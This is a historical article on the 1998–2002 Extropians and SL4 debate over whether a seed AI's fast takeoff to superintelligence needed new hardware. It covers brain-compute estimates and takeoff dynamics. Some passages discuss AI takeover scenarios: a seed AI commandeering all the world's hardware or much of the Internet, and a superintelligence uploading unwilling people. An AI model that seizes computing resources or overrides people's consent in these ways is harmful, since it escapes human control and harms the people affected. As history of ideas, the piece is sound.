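# The transhumanist debate of 1998–2002 on whether a fast AI takeoff needed new hardware

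## The singularity, seed AI and the mailing lists where they were argued over

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human beings. Around 2000, many of them were arguing about artificial intelligence on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. One recurring quarrel was over whether a program that could improve its own design could reach superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, on existing computers and networks, or would have to wait for better ones.

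In May 2001, Spike Jones asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a question on the Extropians list. If someone created a "seed AI" that year, wouldn't the world's computers be too weak for the sudden transformation the institute expected? Jones said he might be "hopelessly confused about something really basic". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: making microsingularities*, quoted the message and replied that the Internet already had enough power.

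Jones could be so brief because his readers shared a vocabulary, and much of it went back to a single essay.

### Vinge's essay and its hardware

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught in the mathematics department of San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities more intelligent than people, and that progress driven by these entities would be much faster and would include making still more intelligent ones. He called this event the Singularity, taking the word from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity. Without it, he thought,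 the world would merely get a glut of riches. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. In the NASA text, the first three "depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, drops "in large part", and a later book reprint of *The Coming Technological Singularity* adds that the biological route also depends on better hardware, "although in an indirect way". Vinge doesn't treat the computers of 1993 as sufficient in any version. He made his forecast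 largely by extrapolating the steady growth in computing power, so his dates are mainly estimates of when the hardware would be ready.

Nobody knew how far off the hardware was. Vinge reported the range of opinion at a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes about fifteen years and closing a gap of ten billion takes about fifty. The pessimists' estimate therefore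 pointed to the 2040s, well past Vinge's outer date, even if the doubling continued. Vinge doubted that it would. He wrote that if the pessimists were right, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new machines, and the runaway would never start.

Vinge said it was "probably foolish" to expect a machine of human intelligence before hardware matched the brain. He mentioned, as a far-fetched exception, that a program might run on weaker hardware if its makers accepted a mind that was literally slow. But he also thought the software would probably be tricky to write, with many false starts, and that if so, a self-aware machine would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment". People who later argued that a fast takeoff needed no new hardware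 could use this point, since such a machine would already have computing power to spare. Vinge himself did not draw that conclusion. He did expect the event to surprise even the researchers, perhaps while they were adjusting a few parameters, and he was willing to talk about what might follow in "a month or two (or a day or two)".

Vinge's essay also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that merely runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would differ in kind. As an illustration, he suggested that a dog's mind running at great speed for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at a human insight. More computing power can make a mind faster fairly directly, at least where the work divides up well, but strong superhumanity requires redesigning the mind.

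### Seed AI and the speed of takeoff

A seed AI is a program that starts out less capable than a human but is meant to become more capable by repeatedly redesigning itself. The idea descends from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes at length. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design a still better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument begins with a machine that already surpasses humans, whereas a seed AI begins with only some skill at programming and the ability to work on its own code. If the revised program is a slightly better programmer, it can find improvements that the earlier version missed, and the process can continue unless the improvements run out.

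Whether a program's self-improvements run out depends partly on hardware. A program can improve by using the same computer more cleverly, or by getting more or better computers. Rewriting code might take a fast program minutes, but designing a new chip, building the factory and shipping the product took the industry years. A program that needed new chips at every step would improve at about the industry's pace, at least until it learned to manufacture faster than people do.

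The lists called the quick version a "hard takeoff" and the gradual one a "soft takeoff" or "Slow Singularity". In this report, a fast takeoff means a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within hours to months, and a slow takeoff means the same rise over years or decades. List members used the terms more loosely. In April 2002 Jones, posting as spike66 (2002), recalled in *singularity logic loop* how a group had discussed the various models at Extro-5, the Extropy Institute's 2001 conference. He described only the most extreme model, in which the emerging AI writes all the software it still needs in the last few minutes before the Singularity, with no human guidance, and then moves every sentient creature into a simulation so smoothly that none notices. He thought Yudkowsky and others favoured this view, and asked the "hard takeoff fans" whether he had it right.

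He was partly right. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, agreed that any true superintelligence could do this. But he knew of only one person who had talked about uploading unwilling people to save computing resources. That was Michael Anissimov, another participant, who might since have changed his mind. Yudkowsky thought it would violate "Friendliness", his word for the benevolence toward humans that he wanted to build into an AI. The exchange mostly shows that a fast takeoff is a claim about speed, and that people who accepted it could disagree entirely about what the resulting machine would do.

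A person could expect a fast takeoff and still think the necessary computers were half a century away. In another message, *Re: Posthuman Politics*, spike counted himself among those who expected "about 50 more years before a hard takeoff singularity", and wished the lists had names for the schools of thought on timing.

In the 2001 question, Jones assumed that weak hardware would make the takeoff slow, but it might instead prevent one. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, spike also raised the prospect of a slow or failed takeoff, wondering whether some AIs might turn against technological progress, as human Luddites have, and so produce a soft takeoff or a series of failed starts. A reply under the heading *Who Owns The Singularity?* ruled out a soft takeoff and predicted "hard takeoff or no takeoff". That position depends on a threshold below which self-improvement stalls and above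 which it runs away. Someone who expects intelligence to increase smoothly with computing power has no reason to accept such a threshold.

### The lists and the people on them

The older list belonged to a movement that had political views as well as an interest in technology. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024), a study of transhumanist political thought that draws on the Extropians archive, traces the movement to Max More, a British philosopher and advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and Tom W. Bell. As students at the University of Southern California, the two started a magazine in 1988 called *Extropy*, their term for the opposite of entropy. They later founded the Extropy Institute and helped to maintain the Extropians list, which soon drew transhumanists from across the West. More admired Hayek and Ayn Rand, thought the free market was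 the most efficient way to coordinate a society, and rejected formal political organisations, including libertarian parties. According to the study, most extropians hoped private contracts would replace the state altogether, so an AI that uploads people without their consent was bound to need some defending on the list.

Bell and Taillandier are interested in visions of world order, and for this period they concentrate on two leading theorists, More and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so their study is a better guide to the movement's doctrines than to the people who argued about processors. They find that computing and AI had joined biology as the technologies in which transhumanists placed their hopes, a change they date to the early Cold War. They also find that transhumanists across the political spectrum expected to remake the world by re-engineering human nature and treated better institutions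 as secondary. To people who thought that way, the power of next year's computers could matter about as much as an election does to others. Bell and Taillandier also note that every thinker in their sample is a man, which they attribute to transhumanism being male-dominated.

In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled that the movement began with two graduate students who had no money, and said that he later ran a leading cryonics organisation for a decade. The Observer (1995) reported on a gathering in Culver City and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years, or about thirty-five a day.

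SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", split off from this list. Level four was the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about future technology was. According to the participant's memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Yudkowsky had argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they already know, and he started SL4 for people who could discuss the most shocking material. The participant remembers AGI, AI with general human-like abilities, as the big subject there, and whether it would be safe by default as an important question. He is working from memory and says he isn't sure who was on the list. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first SL4 message to 6 February 2000.

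Yudkowsky had been moving from discussion toward organisation for some time. An announcement headed *LIST: Singularitarians* offered places on an earlier, restricted list to people with "time, brains, influence, or money". In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how bodies like the Extropy Institute had found their first funders and volunteers, while insisting that he was not promising anything by asking. The Singularity Institute was founded on 27 July 2000. By the time of Jones's question, Yudkowsky was arguing about fast takeoff while working for an organisation that aimed to bring one about.

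The others came from several fields. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on the encryption program PGP and, according to CryptoCoinsNews, was the first person to receive a Bitcoin transaction. Robin Hanson is an economist who was an associate professor at George Mason University by 2013, when he, Yudkowsky and colleagues published their later debate on the subject as a book. Finney, Hanson and Vinge all took part in the list's September 1998 discussion of the Singularity, a selection of which survives (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Ben Goertzel was building his own AI system. Eugene Leitl argued for purpose-built hardware, and J. Andrew Rogers and Robert Bradbury also joined the technical arguments.

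Some people changed their minds about whether new hardware was needed. Dan Clemmensen wrote a short paper on routes to the Singularity in 1996, when he believed that reaching it would require new peripherals (devices that attach to a computer). In January 2002 he told the SL4 list that he had changed his mind soon after writing the paper and that it was lost, but Broderick had kept a copy and posted it to the list (Broderick 2002, *Paths to the Singularity*).

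### What a seed AI could have run on

Around 2000, there were three sources of large-scale computing power. The most powerful single machines were supercomputers, which joined thousands of processors in one installation with special high-speed links. IBM's ASCI White, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the world ranking in November 2000 with about 4.9 trillion arithmetic operations per second on the standard test. There were few machines of that class, and governments owned most of them.

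A Beowulf cluster, the cheap alternative, linked ordinary computers over a fast local network and used free software to make them work as one machine. Avalon, which researchers at Los Alamos built in 1998 from 140 processors, managed about 48 billion operations per second on the same test. That was a hundredth of ASCI White's speed, but a university department or a small company could afford to build a similar cluster.

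Many home and office computers on the Internet were also idle for most of the day. SETI@home, which from 1999 used volunteers' computers to search radio recordings for alien signals, was getting more than ten trillion operations per second from them by about 2001. This was more than ASCI White delivered, and it came from a small fraction of the computers online.

The totals make the Internet look more capable than it was, though, because messages between its computers were slow. A message crossed a supercomputer in millionths of a second, but could easily take a tenth of a second between two homes. In that time a one-gigahertz processor, a good desktop chip in 2000, goes through a hundred million cycles. The delay hardly mattered to SETI@home, because each computer fetched a piece of recording, worked on it alone for hours and sent back the result. A program whose parts had to exchange results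 at every step would have spent nearly all its time waiting.

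## Estimates of the hardware a mind would need, 1997–1999

Whether ASCI White's 4.9 trillion operations per second were plenty for an AI or far too few depended on how many operations thinking takes, and the brain was the only working example. In 1998 Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast Vinge had reported, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both published estimates of how fast a computer would have to be to match the brain. Bostrom thanked Hal Finney and Robin Hanson for comments on his drafts. In February 1999, members of the Extropians list argued about whether anyone could build such a machine, or a far larger one, with the technology of the day.

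### Moravec's retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it refreshes them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed roughly 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. A computer doing the retina's work would therefore need:

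1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, so he estimated that the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty in Moravec's estimate comes from multiplying by 100,000. He scaled by volume, but he also estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given one million MIPS, and by his account the best supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million. Volume is probably the better guide, since much of the brain's bulk is wiring and a typical neuron in the cortex has far more connections than one in the retina. But Moravec did not defend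 the choice, which changes the estimate by a factor of 100.

He also assumed very efficient programs. His total allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. The programs would instead have to reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue's special chips matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's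 brain plays chess. If the estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison does little to narrow the range.

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass the brain within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use them for AI, because imitating one human would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine when millions of humans were available cheaply. The important date was when a machine "brain" would cost about $1,000. He put that in the 2020s, with 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. By his figures, an individual AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to run on and needed 200,000 times more, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. If power doubled every year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. Doubling every eighteen months, as in the 1980s, gives 2024, and doubling every two years,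 as in the early post-war decades, gives 2033.

Moravec blamed fifty years of disappointing AI research on a shortage of computing power, so he didn't think this record made his forecast absurd. He expected AI to progress as hardware improved. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers' budgets shrank as fast as prices fell, and their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. On his scale, that is roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. Once the available power began to double yearly after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

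### Bostrom's count of synapses

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper one by counting the signals that pass between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Bostrom counted each bit as one operation and arrived at 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detected above the noise, which makes much of the signalling redundant.

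Bostrom projected dates from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, using Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Reaching 10¹⁴ takes about six doublings. He put this between 2004, if power doubled every twelve months, and 2008, if it doubled every eighteen. For the upper bound he gave 2015 and 2024. These dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over 17 doublings. The rounded 10¹⁷ would have given about 2014 and 2022. He allowed up to ten more years for such machines to reach AI researchers, and warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

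The gap between his two bounds matters for takeoff. To run a mind on 10¹⁴ operations per second, programmers must replace each group of a thousand neurons with something that does the same job using much less computation. Bostrom pointed out that they might only learn how to do this by first building a whole brain, neuron by neuron. In that case the first human-level AI would need a machine of about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Although Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, it follows from his numbers that once programmers found the more efficient method, the same machine could run that mind a thousand times faster, or run a thousand copies of it, without new hardware.

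Bostrom argued that a human-level AI would get faster even if nobody improved its software, because its owners could move it to a better computer every eighteen months. A few doublings in speed would produce what he called weak superintelligence, which is much the same as Vinge's weak superhumanity. This route depends entirely on new hardware and is slow, since a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or fifteen years. He expected the real pace to be quicker, because AIs would help to design better AIs and could copy skills directly from one another.

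Bostrom also considered the Internet as a source of computing power. A project then in preparation aimed to get ten trillion operations per second, several times the speed of the best supercomputer, from a screen saver running on a hundred thousand volunteers' computers. He thought brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide among many machines and might one day run across the Internet, but he did not include this possibility in his estimated dates.

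### Davis's disk

On 19 February 1999, in *Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, Jeff Davis asked the Extropians whether anyone could build a self-enhancing AI with existing technology (Davis 1999). "SI" stood for superintelligence. He put aside software, electricity, money and overheating, and asked whether engineers could pack enough memory and processors into a small enough space that communication between the parts would not slow the system down.

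He proposed a disk, half hardware and half channels for coolant flowing through its faces. It had to hold a seed AI and the superintelligence the seed would grow into, which he defined as having a thousand times as many synapses as a human, firing a thousand times as fast. He asked whether the disk would be 10 metres thick and 100 metres across, 100 by 1,000, or 200 by 5,000.

Davis had specified a thousand times a thousand, or a million, human brains, which is 10²⁰ operations per second on Moravec's estimate and about 10²³ on Bostrom's upper bound. The fastest supercomputers of early 1999 performed a few trillion operations per second, so even the lower figure would have required tens of millions of them. When another member asked what an SI was, Billy Brown, who also answered Davis at length, explained that people disagreed about what a mind with so much computing power would be like. Some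 expected it to be merely very fast, while others expected an "incredible genius" at a hundred times normal brainpower and something godlike at a million times.

If human neurons fire about 100 times a second, as Bostrom assumed, Davis's would fire 100,000 times a second, or once every ten microseconds. A signal in optical fibre travels about two kilometres in that time, so it could cross either of the two smaller disks between firings, but not the largest, which is five kilometres wide. For communication to keep up, the hardware therefore had to fit into a disk about a kilometre across.

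### Brown's cabinets

Billy Brown (1999) based his answer on the fastest neural-network hardware he knew of, the CAM-Brain Machine. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis had conceived it at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, and Michael Korkin's company Genobyte was building it in Boulder, Colorado. Its 72 main chips were FPGAs, whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. A month before Brown wrote, Bioprocess Online's *Robotic Brains Brewing At Academic, R&D Labs* (1999) had reported that the machine would hold nearly 40 million artificial neurons, at a time when most specialists worked with a few hundred.

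The figure comes from the machine's design, which de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. The neurons live in a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that each repeatedly update according to their neighbours. A module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells with room for one neuron for every 12 cells, or 1,152 neurons. The chips work on one module at a time and cycle through 32,768 of them in memory, for a total of about 37.7 million neurons. At 150 billion cell updates a second, they update each module about 330 times a second, which Brown called roughly human speed.

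He estimated that two machines would fit into a standard six-foot cabinet. Each machine needed to exchange 400 megabytes a second with its neighbours, and he thought fast optical links could join about 100 cabinets closely at that rate. Dividing the artificial brain into functional units that were tightly connected inside but exchanged less with one another would gain a further factor of ten. With a couple of years to build a special network, there could be hundreds of units, each ten times larger than before. The table uses one hundred, the lowest reading of "hundreds".

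| Stage | Neurons as Brown gave them | Neurons from his own inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 37 million | 37 million |
| One cabinet, two machines | not stated | 74 million |
| 100 cabinets, closely linked | around 10⁹ | 7.4 × 10⁹ |
| Ten units of 100 cabinets | ten times more | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 units of 1,000 cabinets | maybe 10¹² | 7.4 × 10¹² |

In the third line of his table, Brown rounds 7.4 billion neurons down to one billion, and the error carries through to his final system, which should have had over seven trillion. He also underestimated the cost, which he guessed at several billion dollars. De Garis later gave the price of one machine as half a million dollars. At that price, the 27,000 machines needed for 10¹² neurons would cost about $13.5 billion, and the 200,000 machines in the last line of the table would cost $100 billion, unless a bulk order brought a large discount.

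Even so, the machine would fall far short of a superintelligence. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and Brown assumed that each does much more than a simplified one, so he counted his 10¹² simplified neurons as roughly one human brain. If anything, this was generous, because the machine's neurons exchange single-bit signals and a dozen grid cells per neuron leave no room for anything like 5,000 synapses. Davis wanted a million brains, and Brown concluded that hardware for a superintelligence was "well out of reach for pure neural-net machines".

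His reason was largely the price, which Davis had told people to ignore, but his conclusion holds even if price is ignored. One brain needs about 13,500 cabinets, so a million brains need 13.5 billion. At about a cubic metre each, the cabinets would need nearly seven times the space that Davis's largest disk had for hardware, and that disk was already too wide for signals to cross quickly enough.

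### What became of the CAM-Brain Machine

When Brown made his calculation, nobody had a finished CAM-Brain Machine. Leitl (1997), in *FYI:COMP:de Garis*, had forwarded to the list an announcement that one would be ready by the summer of 1997. In December 1998 de Garis and colleagues expected delivery in the first quarter of 1999, and ATR received its machine in May 1999. In 1993 the project had originally aimed for a billion neurons by 2001.

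The team planned to use the artificial brain to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. A genetic algorithm would evolve the circuits, so nobody had to design them by hand. It would test a population of random modules, keep and recombine the best, and repeat this for hundreds of generations. An earlier machine at MIT took up to 69 minutes to evolve one module. The new one was supposed to take about a second, fast enough to fill all 32,768 places in about nine hours. But a person still had to specify what each module should do and how thousands of them should fit together to make a brain, and faster chips did not shorten that work.

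A later version had twice as many modules. According to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, its 74.5 million neurons earned it a place in the 2001 Guinness book as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain". But *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (2001) was still presenting some of the first evolution experiments on the real hardware. Earlier work had relied on software simulations.

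By then the project was collapsing. De Garis had moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought its own machine. His account of what followed reached the Extropians through the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who reposted it with some amusement in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick 2002). The account gives one side of a bitter quarrel. De Garis says the machine often cut the power in Starlab's old building but worked well once the laboratory had moved. He says the chief executive did not pay the full price, and that the hardware's designer, who could reach the machine over the Internet to update it, switched it off. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month. He describes watching it evolve modules, which he found breathtaking, but does not report seeing a working brain.

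Four machines existed, one in Japan, two in Europe and one with the designer in the United States. In 2002 De Garis supposed that most were sitting unused, but he consoled himself that Moore's law would have forced him to build a new one every five years anyway.

### Yudkowsky's answer, machine by machine

Brown had ended his message by asking whether anyone saw another approach. Yudkowsky replied to Davis the same afternoon and answered yes to the literal question. He bet that, with control of all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software, he could run a program that would get good enough to design new hardware before it had used up the old.

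Brown had estimated the hardware for the finished superintelligence, while Yudkowsky only needed a machine big enough for the seed AI. His superintelligence had 100 or 1,000 times human processing power, ran thousands or millions of times faster than a person, and occupied a planetary network. The seed AI was to design whatever further hardware it needed to reach that stage. In his view, then, a takeoff would still involve new hardware, but humans did not have to supply it first.

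Yudkowsky put a seed AI running on one supercomputer at 2020 at the earliest, and one running on a Beowulf cluster at 2010. He thought a seed AI could run immediately, "if we had the software", on a "super-Beowolf" (his spelling), meaning software good enough to make the whole Internet behave as one parallel computer, though it would still need a substantial part of the Internet. He did not believe the claims he had heard for such technology, but he expected it to take far less programming than the AI itself.

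He gave no arithmetic for any of these dates. His date for the cluster is ten years earlier than his date for the supercomputer, which is odd because supercomputers of the day were much faster than Beowulf clusters. Perhaps he was thinking of how cheaply a cluster can grow. The Internet option, as he recognized, would work only if the AI, in its first stages, was already better than people at writing software for many scattered machines. He thought this fairly plausible, since humans have no intuitions for that environment. But a program much dumber than a human would have to beat human programmers at a task they find especially hard, before it had the hardware that is supposed to make it smarter.

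A month before the thread, Brown and Yudkowsky both expected hardware to stop being the obstacle. Brown thought a runaway AI was a serious possibility only if computers became much faster than the human mind before anyone wrote a program that could itself write software at a human level. He guessed that computers would reach that speed between 2010 and 2020. In an exchange that Sandberg (1999) quotes, Yudkowsky agreed that software was the harder problem, so processing power would be well above human level by the time a seed AI worked. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who doubted other parts of the scenario, granted that this was "not unlikely". Brown could therefore rule out a superintelligence on 1999 hardware and still take a fast takeoff in the 2010s seriously.

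### Thirty megabytes

Two days into the thread, John Clark used the human genome to estimate the maximum complexity of an intelligence's seed. The genome has 6 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 1.5 gigabytes in all. Clark discarded 80 percent as junk DNA, leaving 300 megabytes for the whole body. Since chimpanzee DNA differs from ours by only about 1 percent, he thought it very generous to assign a tenth of the remainder to intelligence. That left 30 megabytes, and probably much less, to specify something that could grow in power by interacting with the world, as a newborn baby does. He concluded that existing hardware was probably adequate for an AI seed unless the brain was a quantum computer, which he thought unlikely.

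If anything, Clark's total is too high, because he counted both of a cell's nearly identical copies of the genome. On his assumptions, the distinct information is closer to 15 megabytes.

Curt Adams objected that DNA is a blueprint for the computing hardware, with a limited amount of programming included, and not the hardware itself. Clark had shown only that people could store a blueprint for an intelligent machine, Adams argued. They would still have to build the machine, and until they did, they would struggle to find out whether the blueprint was any good. Adams added that about half of our DNA is involved with the brain, which would raise the figure to 150 megabytes, but he agreed that this made no real difference.

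Clark replied that DNA is a recipe rather than a blueprint, because it specifies how to make something and its parts don't correspond to parts of the result. He also doubted that anyone could know the 50 percent figure when the function of nearly all human genes was unknown. If the figure was right, he said, the large human cortex must be made of "pretty simple stuff", since we share almost all our genes with chimpanzees.

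Adams has the stronger argument on hardware, and calling DNA a recipe strengthens it, because a short recipe can produce something enormous. Moravec put the brain's memory at 100 trillion synapses of about one byte each, or 100 million megabytes, which is more than three million times the size of Clark's seed. A computer running the seed has to hold and update the grown brain. It also has to put the seed through the equivalent of a childhood, a requirement separate from running the adult.

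Clark's argument is more useful as a claim about software, because it suggests that the design someone has to discover may be fairly small. Moravec and Bostrom also thought so, though neither thought that a small design reduced the computing power required. Moravec noted that a few billion bits of genome cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, and inferred that the brain consists mostly of regular structures that learning then shapes. Bostrom cited experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, which then learned to process vision. He took this as a sign that the cortex is a general-purpose learner and that researchers might not need to find out very much about it.

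### How the dates turned out

Bostrom's supercomputer forecasts were good. He expected machines to reach 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and noted in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴. He expected 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. Summit, at Oak Ridge, passed that level in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020.

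Whether Moravec's forecast for home computers came true depends on how speed is measured. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second. After inflation, that price is close to the $1,000 Moravec had in mind in 1998, though it covers only the card and not the rest of the computer. The card reaches this speed only when it can perform the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Moravec's MIPS measured ordinary instructions on a general-purpose processor, and by that standard a home computer of 2025 still falls short by a factor of a hundred or more. Brain-like computation can readily be split into parts that run at the same time, so the graphics card is probably the fairer comparison.

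Researchers still disagree about how much computing power a mind needs. In 2005 Bostrom described the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would have needed about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two hundred times his upper bound. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 review for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. His central figure of 10¹⁵ lies between Moravec's and Bostrom's.

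One Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip widely used for AI in 2025 and 2026, does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low precision sufficient for neural networks. El Capitan, the top-ranked supercomputer in 2025, does about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ at high precision. Both exceed Carlsmith's central figure, El Capitan by a factor of 1,800, but fall far short of his upper limit, which would take around half a million B200s to reach.

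The hardware arrived in 2005, but human-level AI did not. Bostrom wrote that year that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than even. Yudkowsky's dates are hard to judge because he assumed a seed AI that nobody had written. By the end of 2010, the world's fastest machine, China's Tianhe-1A, had about 25 times the speed Moravec thought was needed to match a brain, but there was no seed AI to run on it.

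This counts less against Moravec than it seems to, because he had said that supercomputers would go to physicists and that AI would have to wait for cheap computing. Programs that can converse, write software and work on mathematics did appear in the 2020s. He also expected developers to train their systems on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those that would run them, though developers in the 2020s have used far more than that. Brown and Yudkowsky were also right that the hardware would come first. For at least fifteen years after Blue Gene/L, the largest computers exceeded Moravec's estimate for a human brain, but nobody knew how to make one think like a human.

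## The 1998 exchange on whether human-level AI would jump to superintelligence

Brown and Yudkowsky expected the hardware to come first. Even if it did, a fast takeoff would require a human-level program to become far more capable than humans, quickly and on the machines it had. In September 1998, Max More and Robin Hanson gave reasons to doubt that this would happen.

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one point for long. He invited 34 people, including himself, to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment.

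In his comment, More had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that superintelligence would soon follow. Most people who heard Vinge's argument accepted that one would soon lead to the other, but doubted that anyone could build a human-level AI. More granted that faster hardware would speed up such a mind and so produce Vinge's weak superhumanity. But he argued that a fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that a community of humans could match its speed by dividing the work. He also pointed out that human cognitive scientists, who already had human-level intelligence, had not yet managed to raise it. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

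If More was right, spare computing power would make the first human-level AI faster or more numerous, but not much smarter.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. His reply relates three properties of a seed AI. Power is the raw speed of its hardware, intelligence is roughly what it can do, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power.

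A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. At first, this loop doesn't add computing power, because the AI has a fixed amount of hardware, or at most whatever it can reach on the Internet. Its computing power grows over months as the industry makes faster chips. It grows sharply only once the AI is intelligent enough to improve the chips itself or help develop nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule.

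With power fixed, the outcome depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Yudkowsky described an AI as "bottlenecked" when its gains shrank to nothing. He called the opposite condition the Transcend Point, where each gain produces another that is equal, larger, or at least big enough to keep the process going.

A simple loop illustrates why the threshold matters, though its numbers do not come from the 1998 exchange. Suppose an AI first gains one unit of intelligence, and each gain allows a further gain k times as large.

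| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | none |

When k is below 1, the gains add up to 1/(1 − k) and the AI stops improving. When k is 1 or above, the gains have no limit. An AI could still improve a great deal without reaching a Transcend Point, since a k of 0.99 gives a total gain of a hundred units. The loop also doesn't specify how long each round takes. With a k of 1.1, fifty rounds would be a very fast takeoff if each took a minute, but a slow one if each took a year.

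In a real system k would change along the way. In *AI big wins*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote out his own series, in which each gain depends on the intelligence reached so far. He expected the early gains to peter out until the AI understood its own architecture and could design new abilities instead of only speeding up the ones it had. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that applied rules of thumb to its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled because it could not program itself for new domains.

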